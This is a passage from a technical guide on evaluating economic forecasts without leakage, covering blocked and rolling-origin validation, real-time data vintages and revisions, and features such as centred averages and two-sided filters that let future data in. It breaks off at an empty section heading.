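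Removing the rows next to the test data does not help here. In the example with the falling average, a training set that starts ten years after the test row would still reveal that growth had slowed, even if the surprises were independent from one quarter to the next.

### Blocks and gaps

Schnaubelt traces the history of several compromises between a random split and a rolling origin. All of them keep the training data away from the test data, but the training data doesn't have to come first. Blocked cross-validation cuts the series into K consecutive blocks and tests on each in turn. h-block cross-validation, which Burman, Chow and Nolan introduced in 1994, tests on a single row and drops the h rows on either side of it. In 2000 Racine showed that h-block cross-validation may fail to find the best model even with unlimited data, and proposed the hv-block version. It tests on 2v + 1 consecutive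 rows, also drops h rows on each side, and moves the test set forward one row at a time. According to *Asymptotics of K-Fold Cross Validation*, the probability that Racine's version selects the model with the best predictive ability approaches 1 as the sample grows, but this guarantee means little for 95 rows.

For the four-quarter target, setting h = 3 removes every training row that shares a quarter with a test row's target. The schemes then compare as follows on the 95-row table.

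| Scheme | Models to fit | Test rows per fit | Training rows per fit | Later data in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random five-fold | 5 | 19, scattered | 76 | yes |
| Random five-fold, neighbours removed | 5 | 19, scattered | about 20 | yes |
| Blocked five-fold | 5 | 19, consecutive | 76 | yes |
| Blocked five-fold, h = 3 | 5 | 19, consecutive | 70 to 73 | yes |
| h-block, h = 3 | 95 | 1 | 88 to 91 | yes |
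| hv-block, h = 3, v = 4 | 87 | 9, consecutive | 80 to 83 | yes |
| Rolling origin from quarter 60 | 37 | 1 | 55 to 91 | no |

The second row shows why shuffling works poorly with gaps. Shuffling scatters the test rows, so removing their neighbours leaves only about a quarter of the other rows for training, and 20 rows are too few to estimate six coefficients.

Plain blocks without a gap are also less safe here than in Li's experiment, where each block had 600 rows and the targets overlapped for 20, so few test rows were near an edge. With blocks of 19 rows, three rows on each side of every boundary have targets that overlap with the nearest training row's target. This affects 24 of the 95 test rows, about a quarter, so the gap is worth losing up to six training rows per fold. If growth itself is autocorrelated, the gap h should be somewhat larger than 3, but each extra quarter removes up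 to two more training rows.

Of these, blocked five-fold cross-validation with a gap is the most practical choice for a short table. It deals with the overlap and most of the serial correlation. Like all the others except the rolling origin, it still lets the model train on later conditions, so the model that forecasts 2008 trains on data from 2020.

### What the large comparisons found

Cerqueira and colleagues tested 11 schemes for estimating a model's forecast error. They held back the last 30 percent of each series, used each scheme to estimate the model's RMSE from the first 70 percent, then retrained the model on that full 70 percent and measured its actual RMSE on the held-back data. Better schemes gave estimates closer to the actual RMSE. The forecasts came from Cubist, which derives rules from decision trees, and the conclusions were similar with two other methods.

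The first tests used three artificial stationary processes, each simulated 1,000 times with 200 values per series. Methods that kept the time order did best on the first process, cross-validation did best on the second, and the two performed similarly on the third. Cross-validation generally did better than a single split at the end of the series, as Bergmeir and colleagues had found.

The next experiment used 62 real series. A statistical test classed 31 of them as stationary, and on these, random K-fold cross-validation had the best average rank of all 11 schemes. On the other 31, it was among the worst. The two best schemes there were hold-outs, which train on one stretch of data and test on the stretch that follows. One used a single split, and the other split the data at each of ten randomly chosen dates. Cross-validation tended to understate the error, while the schemes that kept the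 time order tended to overstate it, which is the safer mistake. Neither hold-out moved the origin one quarter at a time, so the study is not direct evidence for doing that.

Schnaubelt simulated autoregressions with 10,000 observations and controlled how much their mean, coefficients or variance changed over time. He gave the models five lags, enough to contain the true process. In each of 1,000 simulations, he compared a scheme's estimate of the share of variance the model leaves unexplained with the actual share in the last fifth of the data. The table shows the mean squared difference, multiplied by 100, for a linear regression. The expanding window here moves forward in blocks.

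| Process | Random ten-fold | Blocked ten-fold | Expanding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.035 |
| Mean jumps from time to time | 2.60 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| Coefficients shrink by 10 percent | 0.190 | 0.167 | 0.094 |
| Coefficients rise and fall in cycles | 0.277 | 0.265 | 0.301 |

On the stationary process, random ten-fold cross-validation does slightly better because it trains on more data. When the mean jumps, it does more than twice as badly as the other two methods. It understates the unexplained share by 0.102 on average, against 0.011 for the expanding window in the table and 0.0004 for a version that tests each model on all later data. The model had all the lags it needed, so the changing mean alone caused the error. When the coefficients cycle, the future resembles parts of the past, and random ten-fold is again slightly better.

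In Schnaubelt's simulations with coefficients that shrink by 10 percent, cross-validation, especially blocked cross-validation, came closer to the true error than the rolling origin did in series of fewer than about 2,000 observations. In short series, training on too few rows hurts the error estimate more than ignoring a slow change does. A hundred quarters is far below that threshold and also below the shortest series he simulated, which had 250 observations. But the finding applies to slow change, not to abrupt changes like the 2008 and 2020 recessions.

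He also used daily prices of the shares in the S&P 500, the index of large American companies, from 1990 to 2015. The models predicted whether a share would do better than the median share on a given day. Random cross-validation was the least accurate scheme for all three models. For a random forest (an average of many decision trees), its typical error in estimating accuracy was half a percentage point larger than that of rolling-origin validation, and for the other two models the gap was under 0.2 points. Schnaubelt puts the difference at around 10 percent of the error estimate, but the models are wrong about 46 percent of the time, and half a point is only about 1 percent of that. His figure makes sense only relative to the roughly four points by which such models beat a coin toss.

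### Evidence from quarterly series

Neither study includes a quarterly series. The real series that Cerqueira and colleagues used had 949 to 3,000 observations, taken daily or more often. They varied the length of their artificial series from 100 to 3,000 observations and found no noticeable effect on the schemes' accuracy, but those series were stationary.

A more recent test includes three quarterly series. *EasyResearch* (Hassanat and Altarawneh, 2026) presents free software for researchers who do not program and checks whether the software's error estimates hold up. Hassanat and Altarawneh treated the first 70 percent of each series as known and the last 30 percent as the future. On the known part, they scored machine-learning models with shuffled five-fold cross-validation and picked the best. Separately, their software chose a model by rolling-origin evaluation and scored it on a final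 stretch of the known data. They then measured each chosen model's mean absolute scaled error on the future part. In all three quarterly tests, the models forecast four quarters at once, so neighbouring rows have overlapping targets.

| Series | Shuffled: estimated error | Shuffled: actual error | Rolling origin: estimated error | Rolling origin: actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK gas consumption | 0.927 | 1.622 | 1.443 | 1.622 |
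| Johnson & Johnson earnings | 0.587 | 1.237 | 0.994 | 1.314 |
| Australian residents | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.052 | 0.121 |

The shuffled error estimates were 43 to 53 percent too low. The rolling-origin estimates were also too low, by 11 percent for gas, 24 percent for earnings and 57 percent for population, where shuffling came closer. All three series grow over time and errors tend to grow with them, so an estimate from earlier data is likely to be too low under any scheme. Shuffling did little harm to the choice of model. It led to the same model for gas, a better one for earnings and a slightly worse one for population.

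Across 15 real series, mostly monthly and yearly, shuffled cross-validation underestimated forecast error by 19 percent on average, while the rolling-origin estimates were within 1.5 percent. With so few series, the difference in bias was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). The results were clearest on five artificial random walks, for which the naive forecast is optimal. Shuffled cross-validation picked a machine-learning model every time, and each one did worse than the naive forecast. Rolling-origin evaluation picked the naive forecast in four cases out of five. Shuffled cross-validation could mislead a forecaster in the same way on a quarterly series that is close to a random walk, such as an exchange rate.

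### Acceptable uses

Some tasks are gap-filling. If an agency lost the employment figures for a few scattered quarters and wants to reconstruct them, it has data from before and after each gap, and a random split matches the task well. If it lost three years in a row, holding out blocks of 12 consecutive quarters would match the task better.

A random split is also defensible for a one-quarter-ahead model that uses only lags of growth, has uncorrelated residuals and covers a calm period. The forecaster should use it there as a supplement to rolling-origin evaluation. Because it tests every quarter, it provides some evidence about recessions that the 40 rolling origins miss, but it does not estimate how well the model would have forecast them.

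The most common acceptable use of a random split is to choose model settings within the training window. *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2020) uses K-fold cross-validation only for this purpose, on data from before the forecast date, and measures accuracy on later months. A bias that is the same for every candidate does no harm here because it doesn't change their ranking. That reasoning is weaker when the candidates differ in flexibility, because the most flexible one gains most from overlapping rows, so the four-quarter target needs blocks and a gap even when choosing settings.

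Forecasters can measure how much a random split misleads on their own data. K-fold cross-validation gives one error for each quarter, so they can compare the RMSE of its errors for quarters 61 to 100 with the rolling-origin RMSE for the same quarters. In the running example, the amount of training data hardly affects this comparison. The K-fold models train on 78 or 79 rows and the rolling-origin models on between 58 and 97, so by the k/n rule, errors in the six coefficients add about 8 percent to the expected squared error in both cases. A much lower K-fold RMSE must therefore come from the later data in the K-fold training sets or from chance.

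## What could a forecaster have known at each date?

In the running example so far, each figure comes out on the day its quarter ends and never changes. Real figures come out weeks later, on different days for different series, and statistical agencies revise them for years.

Each published figure therefore needs two dates. The reference quarter is the quarter that the figure describes, and the release date is the day on which the agency published that particular value. Let y(q, r) be the value for reference quarter q released on date r. Its as-of value on a date τ is

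y(q | τ) = y(q, r*), where r* is the latest release date for q with r* ≤ τ

If the agency has released nothing for q by τ, the as-of value is missing. The vintage of date τ is the set of as-of values for all quarters on that date. *Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026) uses the same rule to rebuild past data sets for forecasting US inflation. If τ is today, the rule returns the latest figures, which is what most people get when they download a series.

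### Four estimates of one quarter

The first official figure for growth in 2015Q4, published 29 days after the quarter ended, was 0.7 percent (BEA, *Gross Domestic Product, 4th quarter and annual 2015 (advance estimate)*, 2016). BEA (2016) raised the estimate to 1.0 percent on 26 February, and by 25 March it was 1.4 percent (BEA, *Gross Domestic Product, 4th quarter and annual 2015 (third estimate)*, 2016). In the annual update of July 2016, BEA (2016) re-estimated most components of GDP from 2013Q1 to 2016Q1. That update lowered growth in 2015Q4 from 1.377 to 0.869 percent, according to *Rough GDP* (2016), a commentary by the investment firm Alhambra Partners.

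BEA makes the advance estimate before all the source data have arrived, and the second and third estimates fill some of the gaps. Annual revisions bring in more complete yearly data. Comprehensive revisions, about every five years, also change definitions and methods. In BEA's statistics for 1993 to 2014, the average absolute revision to quarterly growth was 0.5 percentage points from the advance estimate to the second, 0.6 points to the third and 1.2 points to the latest. Upward and downward revisions nearly cancelled. The early estimates had the right direction of change in GDP 96 percent of the time, but they correctly showed whether growth was speeding up or slowing down only about 75 percent of the time. This matters for a model whose features are the last two growth rates, because it measures momentum by the difference between them.

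Other series differ widely in how often they are revised. Agyekum and Obese counted an average of 12.9 revisions per observation for payroll employment, 10.3 for real GDP, 5.0 for the consumer price index (CPI) and 1.9 for the unemployment rate. Market interest rates are not revised.

### A forecast made on 15 February 2016

Suppose that a forecaster wanted to forecast growth in 2016Q1 on 15 February 2016. The newest figures then available were these.

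| Series | Latest period covered | Release date | Next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2015Q4 | 29 January | 26 February |
| Payroll employment | January 2016 | 5 February | 4 March |
| Industrial production | December 2015 | 15 January | 17 February |
| Interest rate gap | 12 February 2016 | 12 February | 16 February |
| Corporate profits | 2015Q3 | 22 December | 25 March |

The series end at different points, a pattern forecasters call the ragged edge. Corporate profits, which are not a feature in the running example, lag a full quarter behind GDP even though BEA publishes both.

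The simplest way to handle the ragged edge is to use the last quarter that all the features cover, here 2015Q4. Nothing leaks, but the forecaster discards January's employment figure and six weeks of interest rates. Using the newest value of each series keeps that information, but the training rows must then stop at the same point in their own quarters. If the training rows contained employment growth for whole quarters and the forecast row contained only January, the model would apply a coefficient estimated on whole-quarter growth to January growth. A forecaster can also fill in the missing months with auxiliary forecasts, which must use only data available on 15 February.

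In the running example, origin 60 is now 15 February 2016. The last quarter with a GDP figure is still 2015Q4 and the one-quarter forecast is still for 2016Q1, so the numbering of origins and horizons stays the same. The drawback is that half of 2016Q1 has already passed by the forecast date. A forecast of 2016Q1 made on 31 December 2015 would be two quarters past the last known figure, which was for 2015Q3.

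### Turning releases into features

The most convenient layout has one row per release, with a column for each date.

| Reference quarter | Release date | Growth, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2015Q3 | 22 December 2015 | 2.0 |
| 2015Q4 | 29 January 2016 | 0.7 |
| 2015Q4 | 26 February 2016 | 1.0 |
| 2015Q4 | 25 March 2016 | 1.4 |
| 2015Q4 | 29 July 2016 | 0.9 |

An as-of join turns these rows into features for a given origin.

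1. Keep the rows with a release date on or before the origin.
2. For each reference quarter, keep only the row with the latest release date.
3. Sort what remains by reference quarter and take the last two values as lag 1 and lag 2.

For 15 February 2016 this gives 0.7 for lag 1 (2015Q4) and 2.0 for lag 2. On 15 May, 2015Q4 is lag 2 and its value is 1.4. Because the same quarter has different values in successive feature rows, shifting one column of growth rates down a row cannot reproduce those rows.

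Ready-made functions can get the second step wrong. For example, merge_asof in pandas, a Python library for data tables, finds the last row released on or before a date, regardless of which quarter the row describes. On 29 July 2016, BEA published its first figure for 2016Q2 and new figures for 13 earlier quarters, so 14 rows share one release date and a join on release date alone returns only one of them. The forecaster has to group the rows by reference quarter first. The time of day can matter too, because BEA publishes at 8:30 a.m. and a forecast made at 8:00 a.m. cannot use that day's release.

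A forecaster should always compute growth from two levels in the same vintage. Croushore's survey *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data* (2005) shows real output for 2003Q3 as 9,797.2 billion dollars in the November 2003 vintage and 10,493.1 billion in the February 2004 vintage. Most of that 7 percent jump came from a change of base year, the year whose prices BEA uses to value output. The first figure for 2003Q4 was 10,597.1 billion. Dividing it by the first figure for 2003Q3 gives quarterly growth of 8.2 percent, or 37 percent at an annual rate. Dividing two levels from the February 2004 vintage gives 1.0 percent, or 4.0 percent at an annual rate. Even a correct join protects only the raw figures, since a later step such as scaling by the whole sample's mean can still bring in later data.

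### Why a fixed lag is not enough

A common shortcut is to ignore release dates and assume a fixed publication lag, for instance that GDP is always available 30 days after the quarter ends, which works for 2015Q4 and most other quarters but failed after the US government shutdown of autumn 2025. BEA cancelled the advance estimate of 2025Q3 growth, which was due in October, and scheduled an initial estimate for 23 December and an updated one for 22 January 2026 (BEA 2025). It then moved the advance estimate for 2025Q4 from 29 January to 20 February (BEA 2026). The shutdown of December 2018 and January 2019 also caused a delay, and BEA did not publish its first figure for 2018Q4 until 28 February 2019 (BEA 2019).

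| Reference quarter | First release | Days after the quarter ended |
|---|---|---|
| 2015Q4 | 29 January 2016 | 29 |
| 2018Q4 | 28 February 2019 | 59 |
| 2025Q3 | 23 December 2025 | 84 |
| 2025Q4 | 20 February 2026 | 51 |

Two of the running example's 40 one-quarter origins fall into these gaps. The forecast at origin 99, on 15 November 2025, is for 2025Q4. Under the 30-day rule, lag 1 would be growth in 2025Q3, which wasn't published for another five weeks. The first estimate was 4.3 percent, inferred from the later figure and the size of the revision in tEDmag's *GDP increases in third quarter of 2025*. The newest figure available at the origin was 3.8 percent, for 2025Q2. The 30-day rule would also use an unpublished figure at origin 72, on 15 February 2019. A 90-day rule would avoid this at both origins, but it would withhold a published quarter at the other 38.

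At origin 99, the last training row also has to be dropped because its target, growth in 2025Q3, is not yet known. The lag 1 column is empty for the same reason. Filling it with the 2025Q2 figure would apply the coefficient for growth one quarter back to growth two quarters back. It is better to refit the model without that feature for this origin, or to fill the gap with the model's own forecast of 2025Q3.

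The delays also differed between series. BEA combined the October and November reports on personal income and spending into one release on 22 January, which was 57 days late for October and 34 for November. Trade figures for November were 21 days late, according to BEA. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also did not produce all of its October price indexes, so BEA replaced the missing ones with the average of September and November. If a forecaster assumed a lag of one month, a forecast supposedly made in late November would have used October price figures that partly reflected November's prices.

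### Where the vintages come from

*A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) describes the collection that Croushore and Stark built at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The work took eight years, partly because old publications often gave revised figures without saying when those figures became available. The collection holds US data as they stood on the 15th day of the middle month of each quarter since November 1965, with series going back to 1947. The running example uses these dates as its forecast origins, so its 40 one-quarter forecasts need the 40 vintages from February 2016 to November 2025.

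Quarterly vintages skip some releases. Growth in 2015Q4 is 0.7 percent in the February 2016 vintage, 1.4 in May and 0.9 in August, and the second estimate of 1.0 percent never appears. ALFRED, an archive run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, includes the skipped releases because it stores each value with the date it became public. It suits forecasts made on days other than the quarterly vintage dates and can supply the release table shown above.

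### How much the vintage changes the accuracy

To find out whether using only the data available at each date changes measured forecast accuracy, Croushore and Stark fitted an autoregression with four lags to real output growth. They began with the data available in November 1965, forecast average growth over the next four quarters, then moved one quarter ahead and repeated this into the late 1990s. They did this once with each date's own vintage and once with the August 1999 vintage throughout. Measured against the August 1999 figures, the RMSE was 2.38 percentage points with real-time data and 2.40 with revised data, though the gap widened to around 0.2 points in some five-year periods.

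They warned that this might not hold for other models. An autoregression in growth rates is an easy case because it has few coefficients and its forecast errors are large compared with the revisions. In *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2001), Stark and Croushore found that revised data can make inflation forecast errors look deceptively small. The growth target in the running example is also safer than a target in levels would be. Croushore describes a study by Howrey in which the error variance for the level of output was four times as large with real-time data as with revised data, while for growth rates the difference was about 5 percent.

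Revisions can do more damage when a forecaster is choosing indicators. The US index of leading indicators is the best-known case. In the September 1974 vintage, the index was still rising fairly steadily, although a recession had begun in November 1973. The Commerce Department later changed how it constructed the index, and in the December 1989 vintage the index fell before that same recession. Anyone who tested the index on the 1989 figures would have wrongly concluded that it had signalled the recession in advance.

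Data revisions affect a forecast through its inputs and its estimated coefficients, and Croushore describes a method by Cole for separating the two effects. The forecaster makes one set of forecasts with early data throughout, a second with revised inputs but coefficients estimated on early data, and a third with revised data throughout. The difference between the first and second sets is the effect of revising the inputs, and the difference between the second and third is the effect of re-estimating the coefficients on revised data.

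### Training on first releases or on the latest figures

Most real-time tests train the model at each origin on the whole vintage of that date. Koenig, Dolmas and Piger argue against this in *The Use and Abuse of "Real-Time" Data in Economic Forecasting* (2001). In the vintage of 15 February 2016, the figures for 2005 have gone through ten years of revisions, while those for 2015Q4 have not been revised at all. The estimated coefficients therefore mostly reflect how revised employment relates to revised GDP, but the forecast applies them to employment figures that are nearly unrevised. If revisions to employment and GDP are correlated, the model can even give weight to an indicator that is useless in real time.

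They recommend that the features in each training row should be as they stood on that row's own date. In the as-of join, τ is then the date of the row and not the date of the origin. As the training target they recommend the first release, even when the aim is to forecast the revised figure. Write the first release as

y_first = xα + ω

where x is the row of features, α the coefficients and ω the error, and write the revised figure as y_first + ν, where ν is the revision. Regressing the revised figure on x gives

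y_revised = xα + (ω + ν)

If the agency makes full use of its information, ν is unrelated to anything known at the time of the first release, including x and ω. Both regressions then estimate the same α, but the error variance in the second is larger by the variance of ν, so training on revised figures only adds noise. This assumes that revisions are unpredictable, and in the test by Koenig and colleagues the evidence against that assumption just missed the usual 5 percent threshold (p = 0.055).

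They forecast GDP growth from monthly employment, industrial production and retail sales for the same quarter. The forecasts cover the 32 quarters from 1990Q1 to 1997Q4, and in the table they are scored against the figures available in January 1999.

| Features in training | Target in training | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| As of each row's own date | First release | 1.40 |
| As of each row's own date | Latest at the origin | 1.62 |
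| Latest at the origin | Latest at the origin | 1.71 |
| January 1999 figures | January 1999 figures | 1.86 |

The Blue Chip consensus, an average of professional forecasts, had an RMSE of 1.48. The last row of the table has the largest error, even though it uses revised figures for both training and forecasting and so is not a real-time test. Leakage usually makes a method look better than it is, but here it made a good model look poor.

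With 32 forecasts, much of these differences could be due to chance. The gain from using first releases as the target should also shrink as the training data grow. In a single-feature illustration, Koenig and colleagues calculate that it reduces the expected error variance by 6.5 percent with 20 rows but by only 0.7 percent with 200. Croushore cites a nearly opposite finding by Harrison, Kapetanios and Yates, that leaving out the newest, least revised data can improve forecasts. Both versions are easy to run in the running example because only τ changes in the join. The forecaster should choose between them using data from before the first test origin.

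### Which figure counts as the outcome

The outcome also has vintages, so a forecast's error depends on which one it is scored against. A forecast of 1.0 percent for 2015Q4 would have been 0.3 points too high against the advance estimate, correct against the second and 0.4 points too low against the third. The choice of vintage can change measured accuracy more than a better model does. The best model in the table above had an RMSE of 1.40 against the January 1999 figures, but Koenig and colleagues report 1.02 against the third estimates and 0.78 against the advance estimates. The choice did not change the ranking of the methods they compared, but RMSEs from two studies are comparable only if both used the same kind of outcome.

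Croushore suggests matching the outcome to the purpose of the forecast. A trader betting on the market's reaction to a release needs the first figure, while someone who wants to know how fast the economy really grew should prefer the latest one. However, forecasters can't be expected to foresee a change of definition. Shortly before the US accounts adopted a new way of weighting prices in 1996, forecasters were still forecasting the old measure, which BEA would never publish for the quarters they were forecasting.

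The latest figures also keep changing. BEA's September 2026 update reopened all quarters from 2021Q1 to revision, including half of the running example's 40 test quarters, so the same forecasts could score differently in August and in October. The third estimate is a better main outcome for the example because it uses fairly complete data and comes out before most changes of definition. For 2025Q3, BEA treats the updated estimate of January 2026 as equivalent to a third estimate. As a check, the forecaster can also report scores against the latest figures, with the download date.

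The benchmarks must also use as-of values. On 15 February 2016, the naive forecast for 2016Q1 is 0.7 percent, regardless of any later BEA revisions to the 2015Q4 figure.

### A recent test, and a suspicious table

The most direct recent comparison of real-time and revised data is by Agyekum and Obese (August 2026), who forecast US consumer price inflation 3, 6 and 12 months ahead with eight models. Four were traditional: the naive forecast, an autoregression, a Phillips curve (which adds unemployment to current inflation) and a linear regression on nine features. The other four were machine-learning methods: a random forest, gradient boosting, a regularised regression and support vector regression. Agyekum and Obese re-estimated each model every month on an expanding window, which gave 208, 206 and 204 forecasts at the three horizons. They did this once with the features as they stood on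 the day of each CPI release and once with today's figures, and scored both sets of forecasts against today's figures.

For the three models that use only inflation and unemployment, the two RMSEs always differed by less than 0.01 points. Gradient boosting did better on real-time data at 12 months, with an RMSE of 1.30 against 1.45. The linear regression on nine features was more than 20 percent worse on real-time data at 6 and 12 months. After setting aside one numerical failure, Agyekum and Obese found that none of the 24 differences was statistically significant, but they point out that a couple of hundred overlapping forecasts are too few to detect modest effects.

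The features that the random forest relied on changed much more. Agyekum and Obese measured this with SHAP values, which divide each forecast into contributions from each feature. At 3 months, inflation in the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index ranked sixth of nine features on real-time data, with an average contribution of 0.039, and first on revised data, with 0.778. The contribution of current CPI inflation fell from 0.834 to 0.223. They attribute the change to hindsight, arguing that PCE inflation is revised so much that its first figures are uninformative.

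The evidence for those large revisions is a table comparing the first and the latest values of year-on-year growth, in percentage points.

| Series | Average revision | Standard deviation | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Payroll employment | −0.03 | 0.40 | 1.03 |
| PCE price index | +1.44 | 3.18 | 11.15 |
| Real GDP | −1.76 | 4.51 | 15.13 |

The GDP numbers are implausibly large. BEA reports that revisions to quarterly growth at an annual rate average 1.2 points without regard to sign, with a standard deviation of 1.0, which implies a typical (root mean square) revision of about √(1.2² + 1.0²) = 1.6 points. Year-on-year growth is roughly the average of four such rates, so its revisions should be smaller, but the numbers here are nearly three times as large. BEA's 2018 comprehensive update changed no year's growth by more than 0.3 points (BEA 2018).

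Changes of base year are a likely explanation. If the first figure for a quarter is in new prices and the first figure for the same quarter a year earlier is in old prices, dividing the first by the second gives false growth, as in the example from 2003. Moving the base year forward raises the level of real GDP and lowers a price index, because the index now equals 100 in a later year. First-release growth would be too high for GDP and too low for PCE prices, so the "revisions" should be negative for GDP and positive for PCE, as they are in the table. CPI and payroll employment had no change of base year in this period, and their revisions are small.

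The size is about right too. BEA changed the base year five times between 2003 and 2023, and each change distorts four quarters, so the changes would affect about 20 of the 105 quarters in the sample. To produce an average revision of −1.76, each change would have to create a false jump of about 9 percent, which is close to the 7 percent between the vintages that Croushore shows. Jumps of that size alone would produce a standard deviation of 3.6 points.

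This leaves the finding about PCE inflation in doubt. If the same faulty growth rates went into the real-time features, the random forest ignored PCE inflation because the data processing had corrupted it. That could also explain why the linear regression on nine features was hurt most, since trees, unlike a linear model, can isolate a few absurd values. The paper's formulas take all features as of a single date, which would avoid the problem if the code also took both levels in each growth rate as of that date. Recomputing each growth rate with both levels from the same vintage would settle the question.

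Release timing may also contribute. PCE prices normally come out about two weeks after the CPI for the same month, so the revised data set contains a figure that no forecaster had on the day of the CPI release. The two inflation rates also move closely together, so a forest can switch from one to the other with little change in accuracy. *Should forecasters use real-time data to evaluate leading indicator models* reports a similar pattern for German GDP. Real-time data hardly changed the models' relative accuracy, but revised data may have understated the value of business and consumer surveys.

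### Allowing for revisions in the forecast range

Forecasters often publish a range with their forecast. If the range is meant to contain the revised figure, it has to allow for the revision as well as for the forecast error. Kuang (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data*, writes the later figure B as

B = m + E + D

where m is the forecast of the first release, E the error of that forecast and D the revision. The obvious way to estimate the uncertainty is to collect past cases in which both E and D are known, but there are few of them. Archives of releases contain many more revisions, including those for periods when nobody recorded a forecast. In Kuang's application to PCE inflation, the typical data set had 49 complete pairs but 258 revisions.

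Kuang uses the long archive to estimate how revisions depend on the first release and the calendar month, and combines this estimate with the distribution of recent forecast errors. With more weight on recent data, the resulting 90 percent ranges for four US inflation series contained 124 of 134 later figures. A more elaborate model of successive releases covered later figures equally well, but its ranges were about 50 percent wider.

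Adding the variances of E and D may not give the variance of their sum, because the two may be correlated. If each has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 1.8 when their correlation is −0.1 and 3.6 when it is 0.8.

The method should appeal to anyone with a short quarterly record. The running example has only 40 one-quarter forecast errors, while the archives hold GDP revisions going back to 1965. But Kuang tested the method only on monthly inflation, and it assumes that the agency will revise its figures as it has in the past, which a comprehensive update with new definitions could make false.

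## Which ways of building features let the future in?

Release dates and vintages determine which raw figures a forecaster may use at each origin, but most features combine several figures. An estimate of the GDP trend at the end of 2015 can depend on figures from 2017 or 2020, even if every figure has the correct release date. This usually happens because the forecaster computes the features for all 100 quarters at once, before moving the origin. Hewamalage and colleagues warn against smoothing, decomposing or normalising a full series before splitting it.

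### Centred averages

A moving average smooths noise in quarterly growth. A centred three-quarter average combines each quarter with the ones before and after it, while a trailing one combines it with the two before it. The table compares them for the invented series of 2, 3, 1, 2, 4 and 3 percent.

| Origin | Centred average | Trailing average | Growth in the next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 2.00 | (2 + 3 + 1) / 3 = 2.00 | 2 |
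| 4 | (1 + 2 + 4) / 3 = 2.33 | (3 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 2.00 | 4 |
| 5 | (2 + 4 + 3) / 3 = 3.00 | (1 + 2 + 4) / 3 = 2.33 | 3 |

At origin 5, the centred average includes growth in quarter 6, which is the figure to forecast. If the last two growth rates are also features, the target follows exactly:

yₜ₊₁ = 3cₜ − yₜ − yₜ₋₁

where cₜ is the centred average. At origin 5 this gives 9 − 4 − 2 = 3. A regression with enough rows finds these coefficients, and its test RMSE is zero. Without the two lags the leak is smaller but still large. If growth were pure noise, the centred average would have a correlation of 0.58 with growth in the next quarter and would seem to cut the RMSE by 18 percent. The trailing average would have a correlation of zero.

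Recomputing the centred average at each origin does not remove the leak. At origin 60 the data end with quarter 60, but the centred average for quarter 59 includes quarter 60, which is the target of that training row. The regression still learns the coefficients 3, −1 and −1. In the forecast row, quarter 61 is missing, so the software may average the two quarters it has. The leak then makes the model worse, because the forecast always equals the average of the last two growth rates, whatever the other indicators show. To avoid this, the feature in each row may use only data up to that row's date, as a trailing three-quarter average does. The trailing average lags, because it describes growth centred one quarter earlier.

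Hossain and Gani (2026), in *Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends*, measured how much such repairs reduce accuracy. From satellite records, they predicted whether lakes on the Greenland ice sheet would drain, refreeze or end up under snow. They replaced interpolation, centred smoothing and whole-season statistics with versions that use only earlier days. The original features were more accurate by at most 1.3 percentage points, and with whole regions held out they were less accurate at nine of 14 dates. The original smoothing window reached six days ahead, which helps little when the outcome is months away. In the quarterly example, a window that reaches one quarter ahead covers the whole forecast horizon.

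### Two-sided trend filters

Economists often want to know how far GDP is above or below its trend. The Hodrick–Prescott (HP) filter estimates the trend g by minimising

Σ(yₜ − gₜ)² + 1600 Σ[(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) − (gₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₂)]²

where y is usually the logarithm of GDP. The first sum keeps the trend close to the data and the second penalises changes in its slope. The number 1600 is the usual setting for quarterly data. As Hamilton (2016), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, explains, the trend at any date depends on the observations at all dates. In the middle of a long sample, the weights halve about every six quarters, so the trend for 2015Q4 depends noticeably on 2016 and 2017.

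Hamilton applied the Hodrick-Prescott filter to quarterly American stock prices. The usual two-sided version gives a nearly flat trend through the 2000s, which puts prices in early 2009 far below trend, but that only became clear after prices recovered. A model with this gap as a feature would seem to predict the recovery because the gap was calculated partly from the later prices.

The fix is to run the filter on data ending at t, keep only the last trend value, and repeat this for every t. The resulting one-sided trend for stock prices rises in expansions and falls in recessions. *Structural Gaussian mixture vector autoregressive model* (2020) applies this procedure to US GDP, starting the filter in 1947 and the sample in 1954 so that the filter already has some history in the sample's first quarter. A forecast test would also need to run the filter on the data vintage available at each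 date.

A one-sided filter doesn't leak, but it has other drawbacks. Hamilton points out that changes in its trend and cycle are easy to forecast from their own past, even when the original series is not. He suggests regressing the value eight quarters ahead on the four latest values and treating the forecast error as the cycle. The regression coefficients must still come from the training window. *Real time estimation in local polynomial regression, with application to trend-cycle analysis* (2009) finds that the simplest one-sided version of the Henderson filter, another common trend filter, puts nearly all the weight on the latest observation, which makes the estimated trend extremely volatile.

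### Seasonal adjustment and decomposition

The official seasonal adjustment programs X-11 and X-13 use the symmetric Henderson filter. According to R-universe's *econometric filters*, a software guide, the nine-term version for quarterly data loses four observations at each end of the series. Agencies therefore have to treat the latest quarters differently and revise the adjusted figures as later data arrive. The vintages in the running example avoid leakage from these revisions because each contains only the adjustments that BEA had made by that date. Leakage is a risk when forecasters adjust a series themselves, such as a company's sales.

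Suppose the pandemic pushed a company's unadjusted growth in 2020Q2 30 points below normal. A simple estimate of the second-quarter effect is average growth in the sample's 25 second quarters minus average growth in all 100 quarters. The 2020 drop lowers the first average by 1.2 points and the second by 0.3, so the estimated effect falls by 0.9 points. Subtracting this estimate raises adjusted growth by 0.9 points in the other 24 second quarters, so the adjusted figure for 2016Q2 depends on data from four years later.

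Decomposition methods, which split a series into slow and fast components, have the same weakness. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) avoids it by repeating the decomposition at each origin, using only data up to that origin. It sets the boundaries between slow and fast movements on the training sample and keeps them fixed, so that a component has the same meaning in estimation and in forecasting.

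### Scaling, outlier limits and factors

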